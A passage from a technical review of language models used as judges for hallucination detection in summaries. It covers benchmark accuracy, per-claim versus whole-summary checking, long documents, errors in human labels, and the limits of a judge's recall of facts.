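They left out the last two groups because those labels are more ambiguous. That was reasonable for their purpose, but Benign hallucinations are factual, so the test doesn't measure whether a judge flags true additions. FaithBench's evaluation counted the Benign summaries as faithful, but they are all unfaithful under the strict definition. When Tamber and colleagues gave a judge annotated examples and tested it on these 84 summaries, it passed 50 and flagged 34.

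### Frontier judges in 2026

Three studies from October and November 2026 tested models newer than GPT-4o and o3-mini. The newer models did better in some respects, but not dramatically.

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 45 claims from each of the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets and asked only for a verdict on each claim. The model accepted only 28 of the 198 unsupported claims, but it also rejected 79 of the 297 supported ones. Its balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets, was 73.8%. Raising the reasoning effort setting increased this to 74.1%, but the prompt told the model not to write out any reasoning, and the model did little reasoning even at the higher setting.

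The 73.8% looks worse than it is. When all 495 claims are pooled, the same verdicts give a balanced accuracy of 79.6%. The 73.8% is an average across datasets, some of which contributed as few as four unsupported claims, so one changed verdict can shift it noticeably. Its 95% interval is 68.8% to 78.8%.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) used a larger sample of 2,992 LLM-AggreFact claims. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, a checker that combines three models. They also tested one of the three alone, a general-purpose frontier model that they don't name. It scored 79.6%, and the full product scored 80.0% on the same claims, a difference well within the margin of error. The founders had no commercial reason to overstate the single model's score. On the complete test set, the best average published by mid-November was 79.5%, from a model built specifically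 for this kind of decision. A general-purpose model used alone is therefore about as good as the specialised checkers.

The frontier model's score varied widely between datasets. It was 91.2% for steps in chains of reasoning and 60.3% for ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to experts' questions, which is hard for every system. On the four summary datasets, it ranged from 75.0% for CNN news articles to 82.0% for meetings.

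The third study, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, gave GPT-6 Sol 2,675 whole responses from RAGTruth, including summaries. The model missed only 5.9% of the responses with hallucinations, but it flagged 28.8% of those without. The three results compare as follows:

| Judge | Test | Unsupported items caught | Supported items wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
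|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 495 claims | 85.9% | 26.6% | 73.8% (79.6% pooled) |
| Unnamed frontier model | 2,992 claims | 79.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2,675 responses | 94.1% | 28.8% | 82.7% |

The two rates for GPT-6 Astra are also pooled, while those for the unnamed model are averages over the 11 datasets.

All three judges wrongly flagged at least a fifth of the sound material. In Jacovi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o tended to miss unsound material instead, even with the strict prompt. The tests differ, so this may not be a general trend, but users of current judges should probably worry more about false alarms than users did two years ago.

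False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose the unnamed model checks 1,000 claims, of which 80 are unsupported. At the rates in the table, it would catch 64 of the 80 and wrongly flag 187 supported claims, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right. The flags would still help an editor, who would have 251 claims to check instead of 1,000, but the model would miss 16 unsupported claims.

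Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly false alarms or misses. Liu and colleagues also tested Perplexity's Decider, a *decision model*, which picks one of several fixed answers and gives a probability for each instead of writing text. Its balanced accuracy on RAGTruth was 82.7%, the same as GPT-6 Sol's, but it wrongly flagged only 3.2% of the clean responses and missed 31.5% of those with hallucinations. Decider would suit someone who most needs to avoid false alarms, while GPT-6 Sol would be better for catching as many hallucinations as possible.

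*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) graded faithfulness on a scale instead of as a yes or no. On 108 items not used to tune the prompt, Claude Opus 5 matched the human grade exactly 70.4% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 71.3% of the time at low reasoning effort and 69.4% at high effort. Most disagreements were small. On the larger tuning sample, Claude Opus 5 was within one grade of the human label 89.4% of the time.

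Scores on LLM-AggreFact have not risen much with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 already scored between 77.5% and 79.5% in Kumar and colleagues' tests, though on a different sample of claims. Errors in the human labels could account for part of this plateau. Strict judging may account for another part, because a judge that requires explicit support will reject paraphrases that the annotators accepted.

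### The whole summary or one claim at a time

The judge can read the summary as a whole or check each claim separately. Checking claims separately makes a single wrong detail harder to overlook but also gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm.

Imagine a judge that catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones. Its balanced accuracy on single claims is 85%. Now give it summaries with five claims each, and suppose that its errors are independent:

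P(a faithful summary passes) = 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

P(a summary with one bad claim is flagged) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 87%

Its balanced accuracy on whole summaries is then about 73%. The judge is as accurate on each claim as before, but a faithful summary now has to pass all five checks. Some of the flags on bad summaries will also be right by accident, because the judge missed the bad claim and rejected a good one. In practice, errors tend to cluster in difficult summaries, so the loss would be somewhat smaller.

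An error rate of 10% per sentence is realistic for a good open model. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator checked 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B, acting as the judge, disagreed with the annotator on 10.0% to 14.3% of the sentences, depending on the benchmark. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 28.6%.

Tamber and colleagues tested both checking whole summaries and checking claims separately. For the separate checks, Llama-3.3-70B first split the summaries into claims, and the judges then received the list of claims with a third prompt. Llama-3.1-8B did better this way, averaging 67.8% compared with about 58% on whole summaries. GPT-4o did worse, with 73.0% compared with 76.6% and 77.4% for the two whole-summary prompts. A small model may need the work divided up, while a large one can read a short summary at once. But the prompt changed along with the method,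 so we can't separate their effects in the language models' results.

The specialised detectors in the same study allow a cleaner comparison because they take only a document and a text, with no instructions. All seven did better on FaithBench when they checked claims separately. FaithBench's articles were selected partly using two of the detectors' judgements of whole summaries, which put those two at a disadvantage with that method, but the other five were not used in the selection. On AggreFact, whose summaries come from older and simpler systems, five of the seven did worse with separate claims. Splitting a summary into claims seems to help most when the summary is fluent and contains one subtle error.

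Hobbs and Hinson saw something similar on the CNN articles in LLM-AggreFact, where the "claim" is a summary of several sentences and usually has at most one wrong detail. A decision model that checked each summary as a whole caught 21 of the 57 unfaithful ones. Their product, which checks the sentences one by one, caught 33. It also uses more models, so checking sentences separately explains only part of the gain. Of the 15 summaries that the product judged correctly and the decision model did not, eight depended on isolating a single sentence. The unnamed frontier model also checked whole summaries, but it scored 75.0% on a sample of these articles, just below the product's 77.1%.

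Splitting a summary into separate claims can also destroy meaning. A judge can't check "He resigned in May" without the sentence that identifies him. Splitting can also hide an invented connection. A summary might claim that a minister resigned because of a scandal when the article mentions both events but doesn't link them. A judge that receives "the minister resigned" and "there was a scandal" as separate claims would correctly accept both and miss the error.

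### Long documents

Most of these tests use short documents. According to *Fast and Faithful* (2026), the longest document in RAGTruth has 2,632 tokens, or roughly 2,000 words. In LLM-AggreFact, only about 12% of the claims come with a document of 800 words or more. The scores above are therefore weak evidence of a judge's accuracy on a 200-page report or a novel.

For the *FABLES* dataset, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read 26 recent books to check 3,158 claims from machine-written summaries of them. Most of the unfaithful claims were about events or a character's state, and refuting them generally took indirect reasoning over the story. None of the language-model judges the researchers tried agreed strongly with the readers, especially about which claims were unfaithful. On *StorySumm*, a dataset of short-story summaries (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024),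 no automatic method exceeded 70% balanced accuracy. Short stories fit easily into a model's input, so length can't be the only difficulty.

Checking is also difficult because the evidence may be spread out. If a character sells her house in chapter 2 and sleeps in her car in chapter 9, no single sentence contradicts a summary in which she lives at home throughout. A judge has to connect the two passages, and their wording may not resemble the summary's. The finding that 11% of the source is nearly enough may not apply to a novel, because it came from questions about short passages, where the answer is often in one place.

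Newer measurements show accuracy falling on longer texts. Chen and colleagues grouped the items in their benchmark, TRIVIA+, by the length of the supplied text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as a zero-shot judge, had an F1 of 71.2% below 1,000 characters, 72.2% between 1,000 and 5,000, and 62.1% above 5,000, which is only about 800 words. The other detectors' scores fell even more. The items are answers to questions, not summaries, and the judge is a 2024 model. F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are, which would explain some of the drop if they were rarer among the long texts.

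Hobbs and Hinson measured balanced accuracy, which doesn't have this problem. One of their decision models scored 80.2% on documents under 200 words, 78.5% from 200 to 399 words, 74.2% from 400 to 799 words and 74.7% on longer documents. The decline is smaller and levels off. But the mix of datasets changes with length, and they didn't publish scores by length for the frontier model.

Kumar and colleagues had a more discouraging result on the summaries in HaluEval, a dataset whose hallucinations ChatGPT wrote on request. Giving their judge the document raised its balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%. They think the document was too long for the judge to use. The gain may also have been small because the judge, to reach 68.9% without any source, must have been finding clues in the summaries themselves, perhaps because invented errors sound odd. When the judge restated the document first,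 its accuracy fell to 66.5%, although the restatements were largely faithful.

Researchers have begun to build tests with longer texts. *LongNovel* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting hallucinations in summaries of novels. *Fast and Faithful* collected documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, had a language model write responses to them and then inserted errors into half of the responses.

Inserted errors take little work to produce, and their location is known in advance, which helps when a human annotator would need hours to read the document. But they may be too easy to detect. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the same zero-shot judge had an F1 of 82.5% on HaluEval's deliberately generated hallucinations in answers to questions, but between 61.7% and 69.4% on three datasets of naturally occurring hallucinations.

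## How reliable the human labels are

When errors occur naturally, nobody knows which summaries contain them, so people have to read and label the summaries. A judge's measured accuracy is its agreement with those labels. If the annotators mislabel 10 of 100 summaries, a judge that makes no mistakes will appear to be 90% accurate, and it could score 100% only by repeating the annotators' mistakes.

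Balanced accuracy can suffer even more. Suppose that 10 of the 100 summaries are really unfaithful, and that the annotators missed 3 of these and wrongly marked 7 faithful ones. They have then labelled 14 summaries as unfaithful, and only half of those labels are right. The perfect judge flags 7 of the 14 and passes 83 of the other 86:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (7/14 + 83/86) ≈ 73.3%

The drop is this large because unfaithful summaries are rare here, so a few wrong labels make up half of that class.

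### Disputed labels in two news datasets

Atasoy and colleagues ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older sets of news summaries, then reread cases in which at least one model disagreed with the label. QAGS-C has 235 summaries. Three annotators judged each sentence, and a summary counts as hallucinated if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. SummEval has 1,600 summaries, which three experts scored for consistency from 1 to 5. A summary counts as hallucinated unless all three gave it a 5.

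The two models gave the same verdict on 91.5% of QAGS-C and 94.0% of SummEval, but both matched the human label on only 82.6% and 84.8%. In about 9% of each dataset, the models agreed with each other but disagreed with the human label. The human labels could still be right in these cases, because two models can share a bias.

Two adjudicators independently reread all 41 disputed cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of the 242 in SummEval. They agreed with each other on 87.8% and 83% of them. The table shows how often their final decision favoured the model or models that disagreed with the label:

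| Verdict that conflicted with the label | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models reported a hallucination | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Both models found none | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| Only GPT-5 Mini reported one | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Only GPT-5 Mini found none | 0 of 11 | 1 of 8 |
| Only Gemini reported one | 6 of 6 | 20 of 25 |
| Only Gemini found none | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

When both models' answers differed from the human label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 71% of the QAGS-C cases and 87% of the SummEval cases. Across all disputed labels, they overturned 22 of 41 in QAGS-C and 78 of 100 in SummEval. On QAGS-C, the new labels raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%.

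Across the two datasets, the adjudicators accepted the model's answer in 72 of 78 cases where it reported a hallucination missing from the original label, but in only 28 of 63 cases where it found none in a summary labeled as hallucinated. The original annotators may have missed real errors that the models then pointed out. But the adjudicators could also see the original label and each model's written reason and quoted span, and a confident reason tied to specific words may have persuaded them. Nobody reread the cases without this material, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

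Other parts of the design also favoured the models. The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, and they used their own definitions of hallucination instead of the datasets' rules. If they still disagreed after discussion, the decision went to a majority vote of the original label, the two models' labels and their own two. The adjudicators' votes cancelled out, so whenever the two models agreed, their label won. This happened in at most 5 QAGS-C cases and 17 SummEval cases.

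The team also assumed that a label was right whenever both models agreed with it, so it left 194 of the 235 QAGS-C labels unchecked. Any mistake that the annotators and both models shared stayed in the data. Rereading only the disputed labels could raise the agreement among the annotators and the two models but never lower it.

The SummEval totals need particular caution. The team assumed that the disputes nobody reread followed the same pattern as the first 100. It estimates that GPT-5 Mini matches the new labels on 91.0% of summaries, Gemini on 90.7%, and both models on 92.4%. The figure for both models can't be higher than the figure for either one, because every summary on which both match the label counts towards the accuracy of each. Applying the results of the first 100 disputes to all 242 would give about 95% for GPT-5 Mini and 97% for Gemini.

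### Other rechecks

The models did less well in a blind recheck. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues had four models relabel samples from four datasets, including 160 of the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. Two of the researchers then reread the disputed cases without seeing the original labels or the models' answers.

The models' answers contradicted 63 of the 160 labels on the BBC summaries (39.4%). The researchers found that the models were wrong in 36 of these cases and the label was wrong in the other 27, so the label error rate was at least 16.9%, which is high. GPT-4 and three weaker models did the relabelling, so the difference from Atasoy and colleagues' result may come from better models as well as from the blind procedure. Across the four datasets, when the models were more than 95% confident in an answer that contradicted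 the label, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked a broader sample of 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They used language models to pick out 344 suspicious examples, then read these themselves. They judged that 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous and 68 were model errors. The mislabelled and ambiguous examples make up about 16% of the 1,749. The researchers warn against applying this figure to the full benchmarks, because they had already filtered the examples and balanced the two classes.

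Cleaning the labels changed the judges' ranking. On the original labels, MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, ranked second of nine and OpenAI's o1 ranked third. On the cleaned set, o1 rose to second and MiniCheck fell to fifth.

The corrections also went in the opposite direction from those of Atasoy and colleagues, whose adjudicators mostly found the original labels too lenient. These annotators found them too harsh. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, a collection of news summaries that draws partly on SummEval, the number labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21, and the number labelled supported rose from 47 to 62. Some of those first labelled unsupported moved to the ambiguous group. Both groups of annotators were made up of the papers' own authors, and both read the models' reasoning before deciding. It is hard to say which set of new labels is closer to the truth, and neither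 should be treated as final.

### One bad sentence in a good summary

The rule that one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful is strict, and annotators who label the summary as a whole may be more lenient. *Averaging Bias* tested whether people apply the rule.

A sentence scores 1 if the document supports it and 0 if it doesn't. The strict rule takes the minimum of these scores, so a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence gets 0. The mean is 0.67, which suggests a mostly faithful summary. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should match the minimum more closely than the mean.

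The benchmarks have no human labels for single sentences, so the researchers had five open models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, score every sentence. They then calculated how strongly the human labels correlated with the minimum and with the mean. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The table gives the correlations for the largest model, Qwen3-32B:

| Benchmark | Summaries or other texts | Minimum | Mean | Models for which the mean fitted better |
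|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The researchers use the term "averaging bias" for the tendency to label by overall impression. The evidence for it is weaker than the last column suggests. In HaluEval, the "faithful" summaries are the reference summaries that came with the news articles. The dataset's creators assumed they were faithful, so these labels aren't evidence of how annotators think. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions. When an annotator checked a sample of its sentences, 54% were fragments or too unclear to label. On the two benchmarks with human labels for ordinary summaries, the mean performed best for only three of the five models, often by a small margin.

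However, a small margin doesn't prove that the labels are strict. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the mean was ahead by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed the lenient rule.

The method's language-model judges also make mistakes. One false alarm in a three-sentence summary lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only from 1 to 0.67, so an error-prone judge could make the mean fit better even if the annotators were strict. The researchers calculated how many errors a judge could make before its errors could explain the mean's better fit. The limit for AggreFact-CNN is 17.5% of sentences. The five judges' estimated error rates were between 12.2% and 15.9%, but these estimates rest on only 82 sentences, and every judge's 95% interval extends past the limit. The calculation gives no limit for DiverSumm and HaluEval, but it assumes that a judge's errors are independent and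 equally likely in both directions.

The manual check is more convincing. The researchers looked for summaries labelled "faithful" in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm, 14% in HaluEval and 40% in AggreFact-Other. An annotator reread up to 25 of them per benchmark and confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as unfaithful. One summary, for example, said that a football team had beaten both Arsenal and West Brom, but the article supported only the win over West Brom. The annotator couldn't see the original labels or the judges' verdicts, but had to assess only the flagged sentences and so could have guessed that the judges had objected to them.

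These errors show that some labels are too generous, but not necessarily that annotators judge a summary by their overall impression. An annotator who overlooks the mistake about Arsenal gives the same label as one who notices it and still judges the summary faithful. In several of the AggreFact-CNN datasets, annotators marked individual errors instead of giving an overall impression, and any marked error made the summary count as unfaithful. If a summary with an error was still labeled faithful in those datasets, the annotators probably missed the error.

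The same problem can occur within a sentence. The researchers split sentences from two other datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench, into smaller claims and compared them with human labels for the whole sentences. The mean fitted the labels better in all ten comparisons. One sentence labelled "faithful" states that a resolution passed with unanimous support, but the source says only that "the ayes have it". The researchers reread 20 such cases and confirmed 9. The other 11 were mistakes by the language models, even though all five judges had agreed.

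### How a stricter judge can score worse

Whatever the cause, generous labels penalize a judge that follows the stated definition. Imagine 100 summaries, of which 60 have no errors, 25 have one bad sentence and 15 are mostly wrong. The annotators reject only the last 15. One judge applies the strict rule perfectly, and another rejects only summaries that are mostly wrong:

| Judge | Summaries flagged | Balanced accuracy against the labels | Balanced accuracy under the strict rule |
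|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 85.3% | 100% |
| Lenient | 15 | 100% | 68.8% |

A researcher who chose between them by agreement with the labels would pick the lenient one, which misses 25 of the 40 unfaithful summaries. A judge trained on the same labels would also learn to overlook single errors.

Some of the apparent false alarms that current judges raise on these benchmarks are therefore probably real errors that the human labels missed. There may be few of these on AggreFact-CNN, where five judges unanimously objected to only 2% of the summaries labelled faithful. That figure excludes errors that only some of the judges noticed, so the true share could be higher.

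### Disagreement that is not error

Annotators can also disagree when none of them has made a mistake. One may flag the phrase "a city of the United Kingdom" in a summary because the article doesn't include it, and another may accept it as common knowledge. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) labels unclear cases "questionable" and labels additions "benign" if general knowledge supports them and a reader would find them "acceptable or welcomed".

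The definition of "benign" depends partly on the reader's taste, and the annotators found it hard to apply consistently. Most of the 11 annotators were experts in hallucination detection. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.748 for the clear cases, which were the summaries labeled consistent or unwanted. Adding benign summaries to the consistent group lowered it to 0.679, and adding questionable ones as a third class lowered it to 0.58. These values were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences, and alpha was sometimes as low as 0 when they worked independently.

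The choice of which labels to count as hallucinations can change which model seems to write the most faithful summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49.2% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of ten models. When questionable and benign hallucinations were included, its rate rose to 83.6% and it dropped to joint seventh. It added a lot of background that the annotators considered harmless, so its rank depends mainly on whether such additions count as faults.

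Grey-area labels can also hide ordinary mistakes. Ding and colleagues reviewed some of FaithBench's labels and found a summary that credited a golfer with tying a record by scoring two holes-in-one. According to the article, the record was for the five holes-in-one that the players scored between them that day. One of the four annotators had called the sentence benign and two had called it questionable, but it is wrong. Annotators also missed a grey-area case. One article mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize without giving the year, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. Every annotator marked the summary's claim as consistent, although checking the year takes outside knowledge.

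Seo and colleagues found 159 ambiguous examples. The main cause was missing or indirect information in the document in 38% of them, wording with several possible readings in 30%, and a need for outside knowledge in 20%. In one example of the last kind, a reader had to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. The two best models in the study, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of the clear examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. A benchmark with only two labels will count one model as wrong whenever the two disagree on an ambiguous example, even if both readings are reasonable.

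A mismatch between the judge's instructions and the annotators' can have an even larger effect. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) gave several judges 900 answers to general questions, each with a short reference answer. The human labels recorded whether an answer was factually correct, so an answer could add true information that wasn't in the reference. The judges assessed faithfulness to the reference answer under one prompt and factual correctness under another.

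GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 correct answers with the first prompt and 76 with the second. Claude Opus 4.7's count fell much less, from 84 to 54, apparently because it had applied the first prompt less strictly. GPT-5.4's 381 flags count as errors against these labels, but many of them were probably right under the first prompt's rule. In a separate test, the researchers removed the extra details from the answers, and the share of correct answers flagged under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

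The effect would probably be smaller for summaries, because a full article supports far more statements than a reference answer of a few words.

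## Judging truth from the model's own knowledge

When a summary adds something that the document doesn't mention, a vanilla judge has to recall the relevant fact from its training, and that fact has to be about the right person or place at the right time. If the judge can't recall the fact, it should detect this, but a true-or-false format has no option for reporting it.

Suppose a summary of the Elm Street library article adds that a councillor called Joan Pryce proposed the closure. The article doesn't name the proposer, so the summary is unfaithful. Whether it is also false depends on what happened at a council meeting that the model's training data probably doesn't cover.

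### Cases the judge cannot tell apart

The reporter left out the name, so the article and the summary would be the same, word for word, whether Pryce or another councillor proposed the closure. If the training data contained nothing about the meeting, the model would be the same too. The same model with the same input produces the same output, or the same mix of outputs if it picks its tokens at random. The judge is therefore exactly as likely to answer "true" whether or not Pryce proposed the closure. A larger model or longer reasoning changes this only if the model has some record that would differ depending on who proposed it.

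The judge can still guess. Suppose it faces 100 claims of this kind, 70 of them true, with nothing to separate the true ones from the false ones. If it answers "true" with probability q, the number it can expect to get right is

70q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 40q

Expected accuracy is highest when the judge always answers "true" (q = 1), which gives 70%. Answering "true" 70% of the time, to match the proportion of true claims, gives an expected accuracy of only 58%. A judge might do better by luck on a particular set of claims, but no rule that uses only these inputs has an expected accuracy above 70%.

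A judge that scores 70 this way hasn't detected anything, and its balanced accuracy is 50% for any q. Its plain accuracy depends on the mix of claims. A judge that called every addition false would have been right about more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in Maynez and colleagues' study, but only 49% of the additions that Cao and colleagues labelled.

Real claims usually differ in subject or wording, which can help the judge guess which ones are true. Suppose 60 of the 100 claims concern national politicians and 54 of those are true, while the other 40 concern small firms and only 16 of those are true. The total number of true claims is still 70. A judge that accepts every claim about politicians and rejects every claim about firms can now expect 54 + 24 = 78 right answers. In general, if p is the probability that a claim is true given all the information the judge has, the judge's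 best possible chance of being right about that claim is the larger of p and 1 − p.

### Claims that memory cannot settle

Several kinds of claim put the judge in this position or close to it. The examples are invented.

| Kind of claim | Addition to a summary | Why memory fails |
|---|---|---|
| Event after training | "The council reversed its decision last week" | The training data ends before the event |
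| Obscure person or organisation | "Pryce, a former pharmacist" | Few texts mention her, or none |
| Private or local fact | "Staff learned of the closure by email" | Nobody published it |
| Fact that changes with time | "a town of 31,000 people" | The model may have a figure from another year |
| Name shared by several entities | "Springfield, the capital of Illinois" | The article may be about another Springfield |

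The first problem especially affects news summaries. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, the model's knowledge ends in June 2026. The card is dated September 1, so the model was already missing the summer's news when it came out, and the gap grows for as long as people use it. The background that summaries add is often older than the news itself, which limits the damage.

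Many of the people and organisations in ordinary news stories have little written about them. When Qi and colleagues looked up the names in FHSumBench's summaries, they found entries for only 35.9% in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 55.2% in a copy of Wikipedia. Some of the missing names probably had entries under a different form of the name.

Changing facts and shared names cause a different problem. The model has information, but it is about the wrong time or the wrong entity, so the judge may be confident and mistaken. The document can help, since a date in the article fixes the year and a mention of the Massachusetts legislature rules out Springfield, Illinois. But the vanilla prompt has no field for the article's date, and it doesn't specify whether "factual" means true when the article appeared or true today.

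Some facts also have more than one credible account. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) describes a test of little-known facts for which the researchers verified several accounts. To get full credit, a model must give every account without seeing a source. A judge model that can recall only one account could easily reject a summary that gives another.

### When the document is wrong

A summary can also be false because it faithfully repeats an error in its source, such as the wrong year for Google's founding. A judge can catch that error because Google's history is well documented. But if a small firm's founding year appears only in the source article, the judge can't tell whether it is right, because the article and the summary would look the same either way.

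The document is usually good evidence about the world. If a newspaper gets 98 of 100 dates right, a judge with no other information does best by accepting all of them, and so misses both errors. It can catch a mistake in the source only when it has its own knowledge of the fact and gives that knowledge more weight than the article.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested a related situation, in which an answer relies on an outdated document. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet, because newer RFCs often replace older ones. Each question asked which document specified a given topic on a given date, and the faulty answers cited an RFC that a newer one had already replaced.

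The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both RFCs, but the researchers had removed any sentence that announced the replacement. In another version of the test, the judges also saw a line from an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old RFC as still in force. The table shows how many of 24 faulty answers each judge caught:

| Judge | Both RFCs | Both RFCs and the wrong record |
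|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

A catch counted only if the judge objected on the grounds that the document had been replaced. The judges raised no objection to most of the missed answers. When the same line was labelled an unverified note, or came with a warning that the record was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most of the lost catches, but they also raised more false alarms about older RFCs still in force.

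The left-hand column shows a more favourable setup than a vanilla judge would have, because the prompt included the newer RFC. A vanilla judge with only the old RFC would have to remember that a replacement exists. The right-hand column is more relevant because a source that looked authoritative stopped the judges from reporting errors they could otherwise find, and a vanilla prompt also presents its document as the standard for checking the summary. A news article may or may not have the same effect as an official record. Shah and colleagues tested one kind of document and don't claim that judges in general behave this way.

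### How much models can recall

When a record of the fact exists, the judge's accuracy depends on how well the model can use that record. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write short, Wikipedia-like descriptions of the people, places and organisations in their summaries. They checked 50 of the descriptions and found that 94% were accurate.

That is 47 out of 50, a small sample. The 95% interval runs from about 84% to 98%, so the true error rate could be anywhere from one description in fifty to one in six. The errors were of three types: descriptions that fitted a different meaning of an ambiguous name, invented details about people, organisations or businesses, and descriptions that belonged to the wrong time. For example, for a text from 2016, GPT-4o described Donald Trump as "the 45th President of the United States, serving from 2017 to 2021".

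That sentence was accurate when GPT-4o wrote it, but a judge that relied on it could accept a summary that calls Trump the president when the source article is from 2016. The sentence is now also incomplete, because Trump began a second term in January 2025.

Writing a description is also easier than judging a claim. GPT-4o could leave out anything it didn't know, but a judge has to decide whether the particular detail in the summary is true.

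A much larger study, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), separates facts that a model never learned from facts that it learned but can't produce when asked. The study tested 13 models, without search, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at a club called the Boardwalk.

A fact counted as stored if the model could produce it after reading the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer comes. The model could complete the sentence or answer a question, and had to be right more than half the time with at least one of these methods. The test for whether the model knew a fact was harder. Without the surrounding text, it had to answer four questions and get each one right more than half the time. Two were in the original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two were in reverse (which band first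 played at the Boardwalk?).

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But they couldn't directly recall 26% to 34% of them, and even when the models could reason before answering, 11% to 12% remained out of reach. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. The researchers compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages, with these results for Gemini 3 Pro:

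| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | about 96% | about 83% |

Without reasoning, the model could therefore both store and recall about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. News summaries would be harder to judge, for two reasons. Even the rare facts in this test come from Wikipedia, which has no page on most local councillors. The researchers also removed facts that change with time and questions with more than one possible answer, two of the problems in the earlier table.

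The study may also understate a judge's ability in other ways. Its definition of "known" is strict, since a fact doesn't count if the model can't answer the question in reverse. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. A judge also doesn't have to produce the fact, because the summary states it. When the models could pick from four options, the reverse questions were no harder than the others, so the models could recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

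Recognition probably helps more with true claims than with false ones. A multiple-choice question always displays the right answer, but a false claim may not. For example, if a summary contains the false claim that the Stone Roses played their first gig at the Boardwalk, the right answer, Oasis, doesn't appear. The judge must recall it or detect the error in some other way. Calderon and colleagues didn't test single claims of this kind, so the size of the difference is unknown.

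Extra training can widen the gap between recognition and recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on a specialised subject, a model's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The tests cover different facts, so this doesn't prove that the model could still recognise the answers it had stopped giving. But the drop is a reason to recheck the general knowledge of any model fine-tuned as a judge.

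### Recognising a gap in knowledge

A judge that can't recall a fact does little harm if it reports that it can't. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how well models recall facts and recognize when they can't. It uses hard questions on subjects such as law, health and business, which models answer without search and may decline. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a declined question counts as zero.

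Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of the questions correctly, and a net score of 46. It must therefore have been wrong on about 22% of the questions, and it declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its published results imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. When Fable 5.1 committed to an answer, it was wrong about a quarter of the time, compared with about 7% for Gemini.

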